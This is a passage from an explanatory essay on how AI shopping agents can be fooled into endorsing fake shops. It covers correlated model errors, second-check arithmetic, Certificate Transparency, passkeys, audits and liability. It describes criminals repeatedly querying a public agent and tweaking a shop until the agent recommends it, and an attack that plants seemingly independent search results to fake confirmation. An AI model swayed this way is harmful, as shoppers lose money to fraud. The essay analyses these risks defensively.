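Consulting agents from several companies reduces the risk from a break-in at one company or from its advertising deals. It protects less against mistakes, because AI models tend to make the same ones. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies.

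Newer models show the same pattern. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked models which of two answers was better. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time. The correlation between their errors averaged 0.56, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means they always err together. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would if their errors were independent.

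Adding more models brings little new information. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on judging how pairs of sentences relate. Together, the models provided about as much information as two independent voters. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine equally accurate independent voters would almost never agree on a wrong answer.

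Taking a vote among models can be less accurate than using the best one. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority answer of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the right answer often lost the vote.

Weaker models can add some independence. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim found a correlation of only 0.07 between leading models and smaller open ones. Adding five of the smaller models to six leading ones raised the majority vote's accuracy from 90.0% to 91.5%, but GPT, Claude and Grok did better on their own, at 93.3%.

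People's mistakes also seem to be less alike than those of AI models. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of models from three companies, and cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. A friend who knows the brand may therefore give a more useful second opinion than another chatbot, even if the chatbot is more accurate on average.

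None of these studies tested fake shops. The correlation could be lower for fake shops, because agents use different search engines and blocklists, or higher, because a good copy of a real shop is designed to fool anyone who looks at it.

### The arithmetic of a second opinion

Suppose two checks each miss a share *m* of bad sites, and their errors have a correlation of *ρ*. The share that both miss is:

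*m*² + *ρ* × *m* × (1 − *m*)

With *m* at 5% and *ρ* at 0.5, this is 0.25% + 2.375%, or about 2.6%.

| Correlation between the checks | Share of bad sites that both miss | Missed out of 10,000 bad sites |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 0.25% | 25 |
| 0.07 (a leading model and a small one) | 0.58% | 58 |
| 0.5 | 2.6% | 263 |
| 0.56 (GPT, Claude and Grok) | 2.9% | 291 |
| 1 (identical) | 5% | 500 |

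The table gives both checks the same miss rate to isolate the effect of correlation, although a small model would probably miss more than 5%.

A second check with a correlation of 0.5 is still worth having. It will miss 52.5% of the fake shops that the first check missed, so it cuts the number of missed sites almost in half. But it lets through more than ten times as many as an independent check would. A shopper who hears "it's genuine" from two chatbots should be only a little more confident than after hearing it from one.

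A second check also makes the agent reject more honest shops if both checks must approve. If each check wrongly rejects 10% of honest shops, the two together reject 19% when their errors are independent and 14.5% when the correlation is 0.5. An agent should therefore use the second check only where a mistake could do serious harm, such as on a login page or before a large payment to an unfamiliar shop.

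### Why criminals would rather fool a popular agent

Designing a fake shop that gets past an agent takes about the same work whether the agent has a million users or a billion, but the reward is much larger with a billion. Suppose one user in a million asks a question each week that leads the agent to a particular fake shop, and one in 20 of those people pays it £250. ChatGPT has about 1.2 billion weekly users, so the criminal would take £15,000 a week from 60 people. With an agent that has a million users, the same shop would bring in an average of £12.50 a week.

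Criminals can also ask a public agent the same question repeatedly and change their shop until the agent recommends it. The agent will then probably recommend the shop to many other users. Someone trying to fool shoppers individually can't practise on each of them, and shoppers notice different things.

If everyone used one agent that missed 5% of fake shops, the average number of victims would at first be the same as if people were spread across ten agents with the same miss rate. Losses would be more concentrated, because each fake shop would reach either everyone who asked or nobody. The average would then rise as criminals learned which shops got through and built more like them. Having several agents helps only to the extent that tricks that work on one fail on the others.

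### Checks that use different information

A second model that reads the same cloned page works from the same stolen photos and false claims as the first. Official registers, brands' own lists of sellers and payment companies' records are more useful checks, because an impostor would have to corrupt each of them separately.

An agent needs to ask who controls each source, not just count how many support a claim. *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (2026) describes an attack in which one party plants several search results that appear to come from an institution, a news site and a forum. The results support the same claim without mentioning each other, so an agent could easily mistake them for independent confirmation.

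Using separate sources takes time and sometimes money, and looking up a shop may reveal to another organisation what the user plans to buy. The sources also need upkeep. Chrome's built-in list exposed the DigiNotar attack, but it covered only a few sites, and a similar list covering every shop would soon be out of date.

### A public record of endorsements

After DigiNotar, Google engineers developed Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs that record certificates as authorities issue them. A log returns a signed promise to add the certificate, and major browsers now reject certificates that come without such promises. New entries can only go at the end of a log. Each update changes a mathematical fingerprint of the whole log, so anyone can check that its operator hasn't removed or altered an earlier entry. Domain owners can watch the logs for certificates they didn't request.

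In September 2015, Google found in the logs that Symantec, then a large certificate authority, had issued a certificate for google.com without permission. The certificate was valid for only a day. At DigiNotar, by contrast, seven weeks passed between the first rogue certificate and its public discovery. The logs don't stop an authority from issuing a bad certificate, and they help only if someone checks them. They also don't show that a lookalike shop is fake, because its certificate for its own domain is valid. A brand can, however, search the logs for domains that resemble its own.

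A similar log for agents could record every domain an agent described as a brand's official site, the check it made and the date. Stussy could then have searched the log for its name and found us-stussy.com. Someone other than the agent's developer should keep copies, so that an intruder couldn't rewrite the record, as one did at DigiNotar.

The log should not include users' questions, which can be very private. The log would show criminals which of their shops had got past the agent, but they can already find that out by asking it. A more serious problem is that small brands, which seem to have the most trouble with clones, may not have anyone to watch the log.

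In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026), Marchal, Chan and colleagues at Google DeepMind and Google Research propose much broader records. When one agent asks another for information, a log that nobody can alter would store the question, its purpose and the sources behind the reply. If two agents disagreed, a third could examine the logs and decide. They acknowledge that records of who created what could help surveillance. The research on correlated errors suggests that the third agent should have its own evidence, since it may otherwise make the same mistake.

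### Logins that don't work on the wrong site

For accounts people already have, software can often refuse a fake site without asking them to judge it. Password managers do this, but the user can still copy a password and paste it into the fake site.

With a passkey, people have no password that a cloned site could steal. When someone creates a passkey, their device generates a pair of linked keys for the site's domain. The site gets the public key, and the private key stays with the user's device or passkey service. To log the user in, the site sends a random number, and the device signs it with the private key. The browser includes the domain the user is actually visiting in what the device signs. A clone at another domain can't request the right key.

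Physical security keys use the same method, and there is good evidence that they work. In 2018 Google told the security journalist Brian Krebs that none of its more than 85,000 employees had lost a work account to phishing since it began requiring the keys in early 2017. This claim comes from Google itself, and its staff had more technical support than most people.

People who lose the device holding their passkey can lose access to their account, and a site that falls back to a password or an emailed code gives criminals another way in. Passkeys also don't protect new customers, because a fake shop can invite them to create an account with a passkey for the fake domain.

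An agent shouldn't bypass this protection. If the password manager doesn't offer a password on a page that appears to belong to the user's bank, the agent should stop and tell the user why, rather than look for the password elsewhere and type it in.

### Withdrawing an endorsement

The result of any check can become wrong later, so an endorsement needs an end date. Website certificates already have one, and rules are making their lifetimes shorter. The maximum for a new certificate fell from 398 days to 200 in March 2026 and will fall to 47 in 2029. If criminals take over a shop's domain at a random moment during a 90-day endorsement, the endorsement will be wrong for 45 days on average before it expires. Checking every week would cut this to three and a half days, but require about 13 times as many checks.

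The agent also needs a way to withdraw an endorsement early and tell the people who relied on it. After the DigiNotar attack, it was possible to identify some of those people partly by luck, because their browsers had checked with DigiNotar's server whether the rogue certificate was still valid, and the server had recorded their internet addresses. iTnews' *DigiNotar investigators uncover woeful security* reports that DigiNotar gave these addresses to Google, which was to warn the users that someone might have accessed their accounts.

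A central record of the shops an agent has recommended to each user can reveal which sites people visit. Let's Encrypt closed its service for checking whether a website's certificate had been revoked in 2025, partly because it raised the same privacy problem. An agent can instead keep the list of recommended shops on the user's device and regularly check it against a downloaded list of withdrawn endorsements. It could then tell a shopper, "I recommended this shop on Tuesday, but it now appears to be fake. If you paid by card, contact your bank." Criminals would imitate these warnings, so the real ones should appear inside the agent's app and contain no link to a payment or login page.

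### Outside audits and appeals

An audit can show how often an agent endorses bad sites, which users can't work out from the few questions they ask. The auditor would ask realistic questions, follow the links and investigate the shops they lead to, perhaps by placing orders. The auditor should keep the questions secret until after the test so that the developer can't prepare for them. Podqi's test of shopping answers was a step in this direction, but Podqi sells brand protection, so it has a commercial interest in the results.

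Whoever pays for an audit can influence it, as TRUSTe's example suggests. Formal approval can also miss serious problems. DigiNotar was accredited to issue certificates with special legal status, yet according to iTnews, Fox-IT found that it lacked basic security controls and adequate passwords. Auditors shouldn't rely on another AI model alone to mark the answers. Kim, Garg and colleagues found that models used as judges overrated less accurate models, especially ones from their own company, because the judges made some of the same mistakes. People would have to check at least a sample of the answers, which makes good audits slow and expensive.

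Honest sites also need a way to challenge a bad judgement. The non-profit StopBadware offered website owners a process for getting their sites removed from Google's list of dangerous sites. An agent's developer could offer something similar to shops that the agent wrongly blocks and to brands whose clones it recommends.

Criminals will appeal too, so the developer should ask for evidence that an impostor would struggle to provide, such as confirmation from the brand's established domain. A new shop may have little such evidence, so a human reviewer could look at its suppliers and completed orders instead. TRUSTe's record on complaints shows that having a process may not change anything. Edelman suggested that regulators require certifiers to publish complaints, and developers could also publish how many appeals succeed and how long they take.

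### The case for one good filter

All these safeguards have drawbacks, and there is a respectable argument for relying on one well-run filter instead. Most people are poor at checking sites. In the earlier test by Reynolds and colleagues, participants correctly identified only 40% of disguised web addresses. A company with specialists, a large collection of known scams and reports from a billion users should do much better. When one shopper reports a fake shop, the filter can protect everyone else within minutes, whereas people who check sites on their own may each have to discover the scam for themselves.

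The research on AI panels supports part of this argument. In Kohli's study, the best single model matched or outperformed the panel of nine in every test. Adding weak opinions to a strong one can make the result worse. Central control also makes mistakes easier to reverse, as when Google corrected its list in less than an hour.

Marchal and colleagues warn that if most people rely on agents with similar training, society could end up with a "monoculture" that favours certain ways of finding and judging evidence. Agents could also create a false consensus by producing content that seems to come from many independent sources. Marchal and colleagues accept that protecting shared knowledge might require some central moderation, but they want systems that are open to revision and "decentralized rather than owned by a single entity". Their paper is a proposal and doesn't test whether decentralised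 systems make fewer mistakes.

Like blocking links, a central filter is much easier to justify for clear fraud than for news or politics. Even for fraud, the filter needs some outside check, because its operator may not notice what it has missed. DigiNotar, for example, thought it had contained the break-in while attackers were still using one of its certificates.

### Loyalty and liability

None of this guarantees that an agent will put its user ahead of paying sellers. Consumer Reports' *A Trust Governance Layer for AI Agents* summarises a workshop on "loyal" agents that the organisation held with the GliaNet Alliance. Participants discussed whether an agent should only have to avoid harming its user, which they compared to a duty of care, or should also have to advance the user's interests, which is closer to a duty of loyalty. An agent that recommends a genuine but overpriced shop because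 it earns a commission might meet the weaker standard but would fail the stronger one.

The participants considered who could certify loyal agents. Options included Consumer Reports itself, a new professional association and a movement like B Corp, which certifies companies for their social and environmental standards. They also discussed a "Loyal Agent" trustmark and planned research on which designs work for consumers. The padlock and the TRUSTe seal are good reasons to do that research before introducing the trustmark. A loyal agent can still be hacked or mistaken, but shoppers could easily take "loyal" to mean that every shop it recommends is safe.

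Legal liability would give developers a financial reason to be careful. Edelman argued that certifiers should face negligence claims for their worst mistakes, since TRUSTe could largely ignore the consequences of approving a bad site. The law on AI agents is unsettled, and the rulings so far mostly concern false statements rather than recommendations.

In May 2025, a court in the US state of Georgia ruled for OpenAI after ChatGPT had falsely linked the radio host Mark Walters to embezzlement. The court gave weight to OpenAI's warnings that ChatGPT can make mistakes, and the journalist who received the answer had not believed it. A shopper who relied on a chatbot's answer and lost money to a fake shop would be in a different position. In September 2025, a court in Hamburg took a stricter view and ordered xAI to stop its chatbot Grok from repeating a false claim about the campaign group Campact.

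An earlier Canadian decision is closer to a shopper's case. In 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger who had relied on wrong information from its chatbot about a discount. But the chatbot was describing the airline's own fares, so the decision doesn't settle who pays when an agent recommends somebody else's shop.

New European Union rules on defective products explicitly cover software, including AI, and member states must apply them from 9 December 2026. The rules provide compensation for injury, damaged property and lost data. A shopper who loses only money to a fake shop would have to rely on other laws.
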